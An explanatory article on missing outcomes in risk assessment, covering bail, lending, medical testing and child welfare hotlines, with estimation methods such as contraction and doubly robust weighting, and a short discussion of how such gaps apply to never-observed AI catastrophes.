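# Measuring AI harms whose outcomes are never observed, from bail decisions to unprecedented catastrophes

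## What it means for an outcome to be missing

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. The file shows the charge, the criminal record and the detention order, but it has no entry for the outcome the judge was trying to predict, because detaining the defendant made that outcome impossible to observe.

Statisticians have worked on missing outcomes for decades, in hospitals and banks as well as courts, and researchers on algorithmic fairness have added many of the recent methods. The problem also affects a much larger class of harms, including AI catastrophes, which are very large and possibly irreversible harms. Nobody has recorded one, so there is no outcome against which to check an estimate of its probability. Whether the methods used to study court decisions help with catastrophes depends on why the outcome is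 missing.

### Labels, ground truth and the baseline outcome

A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as a clerk's note that a released defendant failed to appear. Ground truth is the real outcome, which can be used to check a prediction or a measurement. The two can easily differ. Courts cannot observe crime directly, so pretrial studies often use re-arrest as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome of interest. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that if police are more likely to arrest members of one group than another for the same offence, that group looks more criminal in the data than it is.

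Selective labels are a different defect, in which labels exist only for some cases because an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could see. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as an example. Courts now rely heavily on software built from such records. Over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

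Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, use a notation that fits courts, banks and social services alike. T=0 means that the decision-maker leaves the case alone: the judge releases, the bank lends, the child welfare office does not investigate. (Lending is hardly inaction, but it is the choice that lets the outcome show.) T=1 means that the decision-maker steps in and detains, refuses or investigates. Each case then has two possible outcomes, Y⁰ if left alone and Y¹ if someone steps in, with 1 standing for the bad result. Y⁰ is the baseline outcome, and it is what a judge wants a risk score to predict, since the question on the bench is what will happen if this person goes free. The record holds only one of the two:

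Y = (1 − T) · Y⁰ + T · Y¹

In the bail case, a detained defendant cannot skip court or commit a new offence on the street, so Y¹ is 0 for everyone and the formula simplifies to Y = (1 − T) · Y⁰. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses the same formula with release coded as 1. A 0 in the outcome column may mean that a released defendant did neither of these things or that a detained defendant had no chance to. If an analyst counts both as good outcomes, the defendants judges considered the riskiest will appear to be the safest.

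Some decisions change the outcome without hiding it. Coston and colleagues studied calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the outcome was whether anyone reported the family again within six months. Every call has that label, but for families the county investigated, it reflects any effects of the investigation and the services that followed. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels, where the decision hides the outcome, from intervention effects, where the decision changes it. The distinction matters because a dataset with a label for every case can still lack the outcome of interest. In both situations, Y⁰ is unknown wherever T=1.

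The resulting error can be large. Coston and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial cases for which they knew the outcome both with and without intervention. If no one had intervened, 40% would have ended badly, compared with 4% if someone had intervened in every case. The simulated decision-makers intervened in 55% of cases, and the observed rate of bad outcomes was 17%, less than half the baseline risk. Anyone who mistook 17% for the risk without intervention would have cut back the interventions that kept the rate down.

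Whether Y⁰ can be observed also depends on the choice of label. Earlier work on child welfare hotlines used removal of the child from the home as the outcome. Officials remove children only after an investigation, so removal is never recorded for families that weren't investigated and can't be used to measure Y⁰. Coston and colleagues switched to repeat reports because those can be recorded without an investigation.

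### Why fairness measures need everyone's outcome

Fairness research encountered the gap because of how it measures error. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. It found that among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as others to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that among people rated high-risk, about the same proportion of each race were later rearrested. Mathematicians then showed, as Mitchell and colleagues recount, that when rearrest rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate and Northpointe's proportion all at once.

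The two error rates, for a group a and a tool that flags some people as high risk, are:

False positive rate = P(flagged | Y⁰ = 0, group a)

False negative rate = P(not flagged | Y⁰ = 1, group a)

The bar means "given that", so the false positive rate is a share of everyone in the group who would not offend if released, and some of those people are in jail. In an invented group of 100 defendants, a judge releases 70, and 50 of them do not offend. The tool had flagged 10 of those 50, so the false positive rate among released defendants is 10/50, or 20%. The tool had also flagged all 30 defendants the judge detained. The rate for the whole group is still 20% if all 30 would have offended, but it is 40/80, or 50%, if none would have, and the court's records would be the same in either case.

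Outcomes are also missing more often for some groups than for others. In the New York City cases that Arnold and colleagues studied, judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The resulting error was modest, as using only released defendants lowered the study's measure of an algorithm's racial discrimination by 1.2 percentage points, from about 8.

When decisions change outcomes, standard fairness measures can show unfairness that does not exist. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that tutors students at risk of failing an exam, but at an hour when the girls have sports practice, so only boys attend. Everyone who gets a tutor passes. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, 40 of each would fail without help, and a perfect model flags exactly those 80 students. Tutors reach 20 of the flagged boys. Now 80 boys pass, including 20 the model flagged, so the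 apparent false positive rate for boys is 25%. For girls it is zero, because none of the 60 who pass were flagged. The rate is zero for both groups when measured on Y⁰, the outcome without tutoring, because all 20 tutored boys would have failed without help.

The missing outcomes are often the ones an institution most needs to evaluate a new tool. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that wanted software to help it make very small loans. When the software rejected an applicant whom the loan officers had approved, the company could easily check the software's decision against the repayment record. When the software approved an applicant whom the officers had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The company needed to know whether those applicants would have repaid to work out how far it could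 expand credit and stay solvent.

Collecting more cases of the kind already on file does not solve the problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why. Let X stand for a defendant's recorded characteristics. A model trained on released defendants estimates P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0), the risk among those whom a judge chose to release. A judge needs P(Y⁰ = 1 | X), the risk if released among all defendants with those characteristics. The two are equal if, among people with the same X, the judge's decision is unrelated to their risk. That is hard to believe, because the judge has watched the defendant in court and heard the lawyers. Whatever the judge noticed there is an unrecorded factor that influenced the decision and bears on the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still offers only a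 range of answers when decision-makers may have seen more than the data show, and gets a single number by assuming that they did not.

### The same gap in medicine and credit

In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy are distorted when doctors give the definitive examination only to some patients, usually those with a positive result. Begg and Greenes analysed the bias in 1983 and proposed a correction. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is a typical example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, and so learn little about cancers below it. The decision to biopsy affects who is examined, but not whether they have cancer. Researchers have often overlooked the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found it, unrecognised, in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another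 that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that corrections failed on data with few false negatives, meaning few sick patients whom the test missed. Corrections may therefore also fail for harms that are rare among unexamined cases.

Recent work on heart disease shows how misleading the examined cases can be. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms and predict which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Doctors can learn this only by threading a catheter into the heart, so the training data came from patients who had that test. Among tested patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect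 ranking. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than chance.

The models' performance collapsed because of how doctors decide whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram gets a catheter only if something else is alarming, perhaps severe symptoms or a blood marker. Among tested patients, a normal trace can therefore go together with disease, and the models learned that pattern. The two groups' outcomes were also measured differently. Untested patients have no catheter result, so the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days as a proxy, which they acknowledge is not ground truth. But the proxy alone cannot account for the collapse, because models trained only on kinds of heart attack that do show up on the trace still scored between 0.680 and 0.709.

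Lenders use the term "reject inference" for estimating how the applicants they turned down would have repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) presents one of several techniques that infer labels for rejected applicants. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) instead used real outcomes, namely missed payments on any non-mortgage product 24 months after the application. This was possible because people who are refused a mortgage usually have other debts, which credit reports continue to track. Rejected applicants did default more on these products. The proxy is good by the standards of the field, but repaying a credit card is an imperfect guide to repaying a mortgage.

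A purely statistical solution would be to find a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not directly influence the decision to lend. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) explains that lenders' files rarely contain one, because a lender will use any characteristic that helps predict repayment when deciding whether to lend. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger dataset, and found no usable characteristic in either.

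### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers call Y⁰ a counterfactual outcome when the decision went the other way. It is the outcome the same person would have had if only the decision had been different. This is easy to confuse with "counterfactual fairness", a term from the same literature. Under that definition, a decision is fair if the person would have received the same one with a different race or sex, so the protected characteristic changes and the decisions are compared.

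The two counterfactuals can recommend opposite things. Coston and colleagues give the example of a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers never gave her the support a boy would have had. If she is assessed as if she had been male all along, she might seem not to need a tutor. But her baseline outcome, the one she would have without a tutor, is failure, so she needs one. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether "if this applicant had been white" is a well-defined condition, since some statisticians accept only changes that someone could carry out, such as altering the name on a résumé. Releasing a defendant is clearly a change that someone could carry out.

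### Four ways an outcome can be absent

When a judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. This kind of missing outcome is the easiest to handle, because judges released other people with similar records, and their outcomes provide some information about the missing ones. Statisticians use this information by comparing strict and lenient judges, or by reweighting the observed cases to resemble the full set of defendants. When neither method is reliable, they compute bounds, which give the range of answers consistent with the data whatever the missing outcomes are.

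Other outcomes are too rare to have appeared in the sample. Suppose an AI model gives dangerous instructions in one conversation out of a million. A tester who samples 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing no such instructions. No decision hid the failure, and enough further sampling would reveal it. Rare-event sampling is meant to estimate how often such failures happen without waiting for one, and statistical methods for event-free records give an upper bound on their frequency.

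Some outcomes are missing because no system has ever produced them, such as an AI system seizing lasting control of a country's institutions. Unlike merely rare outcomes, these may be impossible for today's systems to produce. If so, even a billion samples from today's systems would contain no examples and would be weak evidence about their successors. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, which all measure something other than the catastrophe itself. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a system can do things that would help cause severe harm. Risk models split the harm into steps and combine an estimate for each. Researchers also use near misses, which are events that could have become serious harms but did not.

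Another reason human extinction is absent from the record is that nobody would survive to write it down. Any surviving historian would find a history without extinction, whether the danger had been small or large. Analysts can try to correct the record for this loss of observers, but no method can recover the missing outcome.

The same harm can be missing in several of these ways. A company that withholds an AI model because its test results were alarming has chosen T=1, so nobody will learn what the model would have done if released, just as nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. The company may also fear a catastrophe that no system has ever caused. A court can at least look at defendants with similar records who happened to come before a more lenient judge, but the company may have no comparable case.

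## Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Judges in the same courthouse see much the same mix of defendants, yet some release far more of them than others, so whether a defendant is jailed can depend on which judge is on duty that day. The duty rota therefore creates a natural experiment by assigning similar cases to judges with different habits, roughly as random assignment would. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) describe similar disagreements among doctors, patent examiners, child welfare investigators and loan officers. In the bail and lending examples, a lenient decision-maker is one who leaves more cases alone (T=0), so more of their cases have labels.

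### How contraction works

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, which uses those extra labels to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers. It takes advantage of the asymmetry that the small-loan company faced: repayment records show the effect of refusing a loan that a lender made, but not of making one that the lender refused. Contraction only ever adds refusals, so it never needs the missing records. It has four steps:

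1. Find decision-makers who received comparable cases, ideally because chance determined who got which.
2. Take the cases that the most lenient of them left alone. All of these have labels.
3. Rank those cases by the algorithm's predicted risk, and remove the riskiest until the share left alone matches that of a stricter decision-maker.
4. Count the bad outcomes that remain and compare them with the stricter decision-maker's.

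Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 similar applicants. The lenient one approves 900, of whom 90 default. The strict one approves 600, of whom 36 default. The analyst uses the algorithm's ranking to cut the lenient lender's 900 approvals to 600, and finds 24 defaults among those left.

| Who chooses | Approvals per 1,000 | Defaults | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient lender | 900 | 90 | 9.0% |
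| Strict lender | 600 | 36 | 3.6% |
| Lenient lender, then random cuts | 600 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Lenient lender, then the algorithm's cuts | 600 | 24 | 2.4% |

The failure rate is a share of all 1,000 applicants, including those the lender refused. Making fewer loans reduces defaults even if the cuts are random, so the fall from 90 to 24 overstates what the ranking adds. The useful comparison is between 24 and 36, because both lenders had similar applicants and both counts involve 600 loans. If the lenient lender had worked in a richer district, its customers might have defaulted less often under any ranking, and we could not attribute the difference to the ranking.

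This method can't evaluate an algorithm that approves 95% of applicants. The algorithm would have to lend to at least 50 of the 100 people whom even the lenient lender refused, and nobody knows whether those people would have repaid.

### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to New York City, using records of 758,027 defendants whom judges considered for release between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict risk from a defendant's age, current charge and past record. In their main New York results, "crime" means failure to appear in court, because state law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

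The algorithm scored 0.707 at ranking released defendants, where 0.5 is chance. That score doesn't show whether the algorithm would improve decisions. Even a weak algorithm could help if judges released people at random, but none could help if judges already ranked defendants perfectly. The researchers therefore needed to compare the algorithm with the judges themselves.

The courts did not formally randomise cases, so the researchers compared judges within groups of similar cases, such as those heard on Mondays in February 2009 at a Brooklyn courthouse. Within these groups, they found no systematic link between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics. They then sorted the judges into five levels of leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest fifth 60.6%. Grouping judges makes the estimates more stable, since a single very lenient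 judge may have heard few cases.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of the people they released from that group failed to appear. These releases could have been deliberate, since a judge might think that even a 56% chance of a missed court date does not justify the harm of jail. Comparing strict and lenient judges helps to distinguish judges who tolerate high risk from judges who rank defendants' risk poorly. If judges ranked defendants as the algorithm did and differed only in how much risk they accepted, stricter judges would also jail the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group. All of these extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12%, but only about a third did.

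The outcomes suggest that stricter judges did not have good reasons, such as something they noticed in the courtroom, for jailing people other than those with the highest predicted risk. On average, judges in the four stricter groups jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and cut crime by 18.7%. Starting from the most lenient group's releases and jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same cut with only 6.3 points of extra jailing, or a 32.9% cut with the full 13.0 points.

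These better results reflect two sets of detention decisions, first the lenient judges' and then the algorithm's. If lenient judges are unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the data, and have already jailed the people who show them, some of the improvement attributed to the algorithm would be due to the judges' skill. A court that used the algorithm with other judges would then see a smaller gain. To attribute the improvement to the algorithm's ranking, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that released defendants with the same predicted risk were equally risky on average, whichever judge released them.

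The researchers tested this assumption in two ways. First, they trained a model on defendants released by the most lenient group of judges and used it to predict outcomes for those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had made unusually good use of unrecorded factors, the predictions would have been too low, but they were close to the actual rates in all four stricter groups. Second, they examined how the same judge's release rate varied between courts and months. After allowing for predicted risk, they detected no link between this variation and the rate of failure to appear. Both tests support the assumption for people whom some judges released, but neither can check it for the 17.1% of defendants whom the most lenient group jailed.

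The paper also reports a 24.7% reduction in crime, but this estimate comes from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision while keeping the judges' overall release rate of 73.6%. The algorithm releases some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to impute their outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They use gang tattoos to illustrate how this can go wrong. If judges jail every young defendant with a tattoo and the data do not record tattoos, the simulation will assign all young defendants the risk of those without tattoos.

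As a severe test, the researchers assumed that everyone the most lenient group jailed would have failed to appear. This shrank the reduction to about 14%, which is 58.3% of its original size. Much of the reduction remained because most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and those people's outcomes are on record.

Judges may also have had aims that the label leaves out. A judge who fears violence might jail someone who would have come to court, and data on court attendance would make that decision look like a mistake. In the simulation, though, ranking by flight risk also reduced rearrests for violent crime by 15%, so judges do not seem to have been accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence. Learning how judges would respond to an algorithm's advice requires an experiment, such as the randomised bail trial behind the methods D'Amour discusses.

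### Estimating outcomes beyond the most lenient judge

Contraction cannot evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient decision-maker in the data. In the New York study, this means it cannot evaluate policies with release rates above 82.9%. It also cannot estimate false positive and false negative rates for the whole population, because those depend on Y⁰ for people whom even lenient judges jail. Arnold and colleagues estimate these rates by extrapolation.

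The study used 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges. For each judge, the researchers calculated the share of defendants released and the share of those released who committed misconduct, meaning they failed to appear or were rearrested. They calculated these rates separately for white and Black defendants. Judges who released more people tended to have higher misconduct rates among those they released. For each group, the researchers fitted a line through the judges' rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which represents an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge whose defendants' outcomes would all be observed. Since cases are assigned to judges in a way that is as good as random, that judge's misconduct rate would be the rate for defendants in general. The researchers estimated this rate at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

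Measuring discrimination by an algorithm takes one more quantity for each group. The false negative rate is:

P(not flagged | Y⁰ = 1, group a) = P(not flagged and Y⁰ = 1 | group a) / P(Y⁰ = 1 | group a)

The denominator of the false negative rate is the misconduct rate that the researchers had just estimated. The numerator is the share of all defendants in each racial group whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. The researchers used the same extrapolation to estimate this share at 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing gives false negative rates of about 65% and 49%, so among people who would commit misconduct if released, the algorithm recommends releasing white defendants much more often than Black defendants.

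The same quantities, together with the share of each group that the algorithm flags, also give the false positive rate. The algorithm had no data on race, but it recommends release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same baseline outcome, averaged over people who would and would not commit misconduct. The raw gap between the groups is 10.4 points, so differences in risk explain only about a quarter of it.

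This method allows judges to disagree about who is risky, but it assumes that the pattern across judges continues up to a 100% release rate. A straight line, a quadratic curve and a local fit, which gives most weight to the most lenient judges, produced gaps of 8.6, 8.0 and 7.9 points. This similarity suggests that the choice of curve matters little. But all three fits use the same judges, so they cannot rule out a sharp rise in risk among defendants whom almost no judge releases.

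The lending example shows how much an estimate can depend on the few applicants whom even the lenient lender refuses. The strict lender approves 60% of applicants, and 6% of its borrowers default. The lenient lender approves 90%, and 10% default. A straight line through those two points reaches 11.3% at full approval, or about 113 defaults per 1,000 applicants. Since the lenient lender's borrowers account for 90 of these, the line implies that about 23 of the 100 people it refused would have defaulted.

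A different assumption gives a very different answer. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe contraction as heuristic and put the problem on a more formal footing. They treat the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. For two lenders whose applicants all look alike on paper, their formula for the overall default rate is the difference in defaults per applicant divided by the difference in approval rates:

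P(Y⁰ = 1) = (0.090 − 0.036) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.18

A rate of 18% means 180 defaults per 1,000 applicants, so 90 of the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted, compared with 23 on the straight line. The records are compatible with any number from 0 to 100. The formula is exact only if, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, those whose approval depends on the lender are as risky on average as the rest. That is hard to believe when lenders try to refuse the riskiest people first. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many settings and compute bounds for cases where it fails.

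An instrumental variable must also affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. Chen and colleagues say selective labels meet this requirement automatically, because the label is the true outcome whenever the decision allows it to be observed. This is less certain in bail court, where judges can release a defendant on a promise to return, ask for money or order supervision, and these conditions may influence whether the person comes back. If lenient judges tend to choose different conditions, a stricter judge who released the same people might see different outcomes.

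### When every expert makes the same decision

Differences in leniency don't help with cases that every decision-maker treats alike. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If every judge detains such defendants, there are no labels for them, and the overlap condition fails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes treating the agreement as a label, on the reasoning that when experts consistently make the same decision, they are probably right.

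The method starts with a model that predicts the experts' decisions. This is an ordinary prediction task because every case has a recorded decision, even if its outcome was never observed. The analyst then finds the cases where the predicted chance of observing the outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5%. The analyst adds these cases to the training data with the label that the experts' decision implies, so a defendant whom every judge would jail counts as someone who would have offended. The final model is trained on both these added labels and the observed outcomes.

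The researchers tested this on calls to the Allegheny County child abuse hotline, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Their label was whether the child was removed from the home, which they could observe only if staff investigated the call. When the model predicted that staff would almost certainly ignore a call, the researchers added it to the training data as a case with no removal.

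On the real data, the added labels made almost no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to ignore. The researchers also made an artificial version of the data, in which they recorded every call with a predicted chance of investigation of 90% or less as one that staff had ignored and that would not have led to a removal. A model trained only on the visible outcomes did badly on these calls, and the added labels corrected it. This is good evidence that the method works when experts are right, but it isn't evidence that real experts are right, because the researchers set the outcomes to match the experts' decisions.

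Another difficulty is that real files usually record only one expert's decision per case. A model may predict that decision confidently only because one person, such as a hotline worker on the night shift, handles nearly all the cases of a certain kind. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They do not treat a prediction as evidence of agreement among experts if it depends mainly on a few people.

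The method also uses agreement among decision-makers to correct a label that is too narrow. Hotline workers consistently investigated some families where the children seemed to be at risk but were unlikely to be removed from their homes. A model trained only on removals gave those families low scores, and adding the workers' agreement made its predictions for them significantly more precise.

The approach fails when experts agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice. Suppose every judge overestimates the danger from a certain kind of defendant and jails all of them. Since none are released, no outcomes can show that the judges were wrong, and the method adds their error to the training data as if it were an outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot show whether agreement is correct, unless one assumes that the experts were trying to predict only the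 recorded outcome. They suggest checking whether the agreed decisions fall more heavily on some demographic groups. A large gap would be a reason for caution, though it might reflect a real difference in risk. A mistake that affected every group equally would produce no gap.

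## Reweighting the cases whose outcomes were seen

Comparing strict and lenient judges works only where cases are assigned to judges almost at random. A county with one child abuse hotline and one set of rules may have nothing similar to use, but it does have a record of what staff knew about each call, so an analyst can use a different method. If staff left only a few high-risk families alone, the analyst can count each of those families several times so that they represent all the high-risk families. Coston and colleagues used this idea to score risk tools against the baseline outcome Y⁰, and they call the approach counterfactual evaluation.

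### Three conditions

The approach rests on three conditions. One is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome follows the earlier formula, Y = T · Y¹ + (1 − T) · Y⁰. This rules out cases that affect one another. If jailing a gang leader keeps a released follower out of trouble, the follower's clean record depends on the leader's detention, so the follower's Y⁰ has no single value. Coston and colleagues think the condition is reasonable for child welfare, because investigating one family is unlikely to change what happens to another.

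The condition of no unrecorded factors means that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics X, the decision is unrelated to the baseline outcome. The symbol ⊥ stands for "is independent of":

Y⁰ ⊥ T | X

Overlap means that decision-makers leave every kind of case alone at least some of the time:

P(T = 0 | X) > 0 for every X that occurs

Together these turn a question about unseen outcomes into one about seen ones:

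P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | X, T = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0)

The first step relies on there being no unrecorded factors, and the second relies on consistency. Overlap ensures that some cases have T=0, so the last quantity can be calculated from them.

An analyst can partly check overlap by counting how many cases of each kind decision-makers left alone. Unrecorded factors can't be checked by counting, so the best evidence about them comes from knowing how people made the decisions. In a randomised trial in Utah, judges set bail from a paper file without holding a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, obtained those files, including the arresting officer's sworn account, and so had everything the judge had seen. The condition on unrecorded factors is therefore far more plausible there than in New York, where judges watched defendants in court.

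### Three estimates of the same rate

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls, and the information on file marks 600 as low-risk and 400 as high-risk. Staff leave 540 of the low-risk calls alone, and 54 of those end badly. They leave only 100 of the high-risk calls alone, and 50 of those end badly. The naive estimate of the baseline rate is 104/640, or 16%. It is too low because high-risk calls are 40% of all calls but fewer than one in six of those left alone.

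One remedy is an outcome model, which learns the risk of each kind of call from those left alone and applies it to every call. Writing m(X) for the predicted risk and n for the number of cases, the estimate is:

(1/n) Σ m(Xᵢ)

Here m is 10% for low-risk calls and 50% for high-risk ones. That implies 60 bad outcomes among the 600 low-risk calls and 200 among the 400 high-risk ones, for a baseline rate of 26%.

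Inverse-probability weighting models the decisions instead. Let p(X) be the chance that staff leave a call alone:

(1/n) Σ (1 − Tᵢ) · Yᵢ / p(Xᵢ)

The factor (1 − T) drops the calls that staff investigated, and dividing by p makes the remaining ones stand in for them. Staff left 90% of low-risk calls alone, so each of those counts as 1.11 calls. They left 25% of high-risk calls alone, so each of those counts as four. The result is (54/0.9 + 50/0.25)/1,000, which is again 26%. (Importance sampling, a way of estimating how often rare events happen, uses weights of the same kind.)

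With only two kinds of call, the two methods have to agree. Real files contain hundreds of characteristics, so the analyst must use a statistical model of the risk or of the decisions, and either could be wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both:

(1/n) Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + (1 − Tᵢ) · (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / p(Xᵢ) ]

The first term is the outcome model's prediction for every case, including those with no usable outcome. Y − m(X) is the error in that prediction, which the analyst can calculate only for cases left alone. Dividing by p scales the error up to cover similar cases in which staff stepped in. If the outcome model is right, these errors average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the scaled-up errors cancel the outcome model's bias, as *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* shows.

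Suppose the outcome model puts the risk of high-risk calls at 20% instead of 50%. On its own, the model gives (60 + 80)/1,000, or 14%. But among the 100 high-risk calls left alone, 50 ended badly and the model predicted 20. Dividing the difference of 30 by 0.25 adds 120 bad outcomes and restores the estimate to 26%. The table shows what happens when the analyst gets the high-risk calls wrong in different ways.

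| Predicted risk, high-risk calls | Assumed chance of leaving them alone | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (right) | 0.25 (right) | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20% (wrong) | 0.25 (right) | 14% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% (right) | 0.50 (wrong) | 26% | 16% | 26% |
| 20% (wrong) | 0.50 (wrong) | 14% | 16% | 20% |

In the last row, the outcome model misses 120 bad outcomes, and the weights recover only 60 of them because they are half the proper size. Combining two wrong models can also give a worse estimate than the outcome model alone. If the analyst had put the chance of seeing an outcome at 0.10, the doubly robust estimate would be 44%, further from the truth than the outcome model's 14%.

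The remaining error is a product of the two models' errors. This helps with machine learning, where a flexible model may improve so slowly that halving its error takes 16 times as many cases. The product of two such errors halves with only four times as many cases, as the error of an ordinary average does. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, prove a result of this kind for error rates, provided the analyst fits the models on one set of cases and averages over another. *Choosing Covariate Balancing Methods for Causal Inference* warns that "doubly robust" describes the estimate itself and does not guarantee a valid margin of error.

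Double robustness also doesn't protect against unrecorded factors. Suppose staff could hear fear in some callers' voices and investigated those calls, and 70% of the 300 high-risk calls they investigated would have ended badly without investigation. The true baseline rate would then be 32%. Every method would still give 26%, even with both models fitted perfectly to the file, because the file doesn't record how callers sounded.

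### When the weights run out

As staff investigate more of the high-risk calls, each call they don't investigate has to represent a larger share of the 400.

| High-risk calls left alone | Weight on each | Change in the estimate from one more bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.4 percentage points |
| 10 | 40 | 4 points |
| 1 | 400 | 40 points |
| 0 | undefined | none can be calculated |

With one high-risk call left, the estimated baseline rate is either 6% or 46%, depending on how that call turned out. With none, p is zero and the weight can't be calculated because it requires dividing by zero. Software that skips the empty group would report 60/1,000, or 6%, as if all 400 high-risk calls were harmless. An outcome model is more misleading because it usually still produces a plausible number by extrapolating from low-risk calls. Unless we assume that this extrapolation holds, the records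 support only a range of possible rates.

In *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways overlap can fail. More data would help if staff just happened to investigate every high-risk call in a small sample, but not if a rule required them to investigate all such calls and still applied while the new data were collected.

Analysts often cap extreme weights or drop the cases that need them, but both methods have drawbacks. Suppose staff leave 10 high-risk calls alone and five end badly. Capping each call's weight at 10, down from 40, makes the estimate steadier but lowers it from 26% to 11%. Dropping the high-risk calls gives 10%, which is the correct baseline rate for low-risk calls but not for all calls.

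An evaluation can sometimes leave out cases where the decision is almost certain. In their work on the Allegheny County hotline, Mishler and colleagues dropped about 20% of calls because staff were more than 99% likely to investigate them. They reasoned that nobody needs a risk score when the decision is already certain, and keeping the calls in made little difference to their results. But this reasoning assumes that staff are right to investigate those calls. An agency that wants to know whether its firmest rules are justified needs the outcomes that this analysis leaves out.

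### Choosing between two risk models

The choice of evaluation can determine which tool looks better. Coston and colleagues compared a conventional model, trained on the recorded outcomes of all cases, with a baseline model trained only on cases left alone. They started with their artificial data, where they knew both outcomes for every case, so they could check each evaluation against the truth.

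The baseline model predicted Y⁰ better, but scoring against recorded outcomes favoured the conventional model. Scoring only on cases left alone was also inaccurate, because those cases were not typical. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth. But the test was easy because all three conditions held by design and the models had the correct mathematical form, so weighting alone would also have worked with enough data.

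The researchers then compared the models on over 30,000 real calls from Allegheny County, each with more than 1,000 recorded characteristics. The conventional model again scored better under the standard evaluation. The two models tied when scored only on calls that staff had not investigated, and the baseline model scored better under the doubly robust evaluation. This time nobody knew the true baseline outcomes, so the researchers looked for other evidence.

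They tested how well both models, trained to predict repeat reports, could predict whether officials would later place a child outside the home. On the AUROC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks cases, the conventional model scored 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the baseline model scored 0.62. If each model flagged half of all calls, roughly the share that staff investigated, the baseline model would catch 73% of the placement cases and the conventional model about 50%, no better than flagging half at random.

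The conventional model did badly because it treated successful help as a sign of low risk. When an investigation and the services that followed prevented a repeat report, the model learned to give similar families low scores. It even rated families as high-risk more often when staff had never investigated them than when officials had removed their children.

This evidence supports the baseline model, but it isn't ground truth for Y⁰. Officials decide on placement after an investigation, whereas Y⁰ is the outcome without one. The comparison assumes that similar factors drive both and that social workers judge risk well. If officials were biased against some families, a model that reproduced the bias would score better on this comparison.

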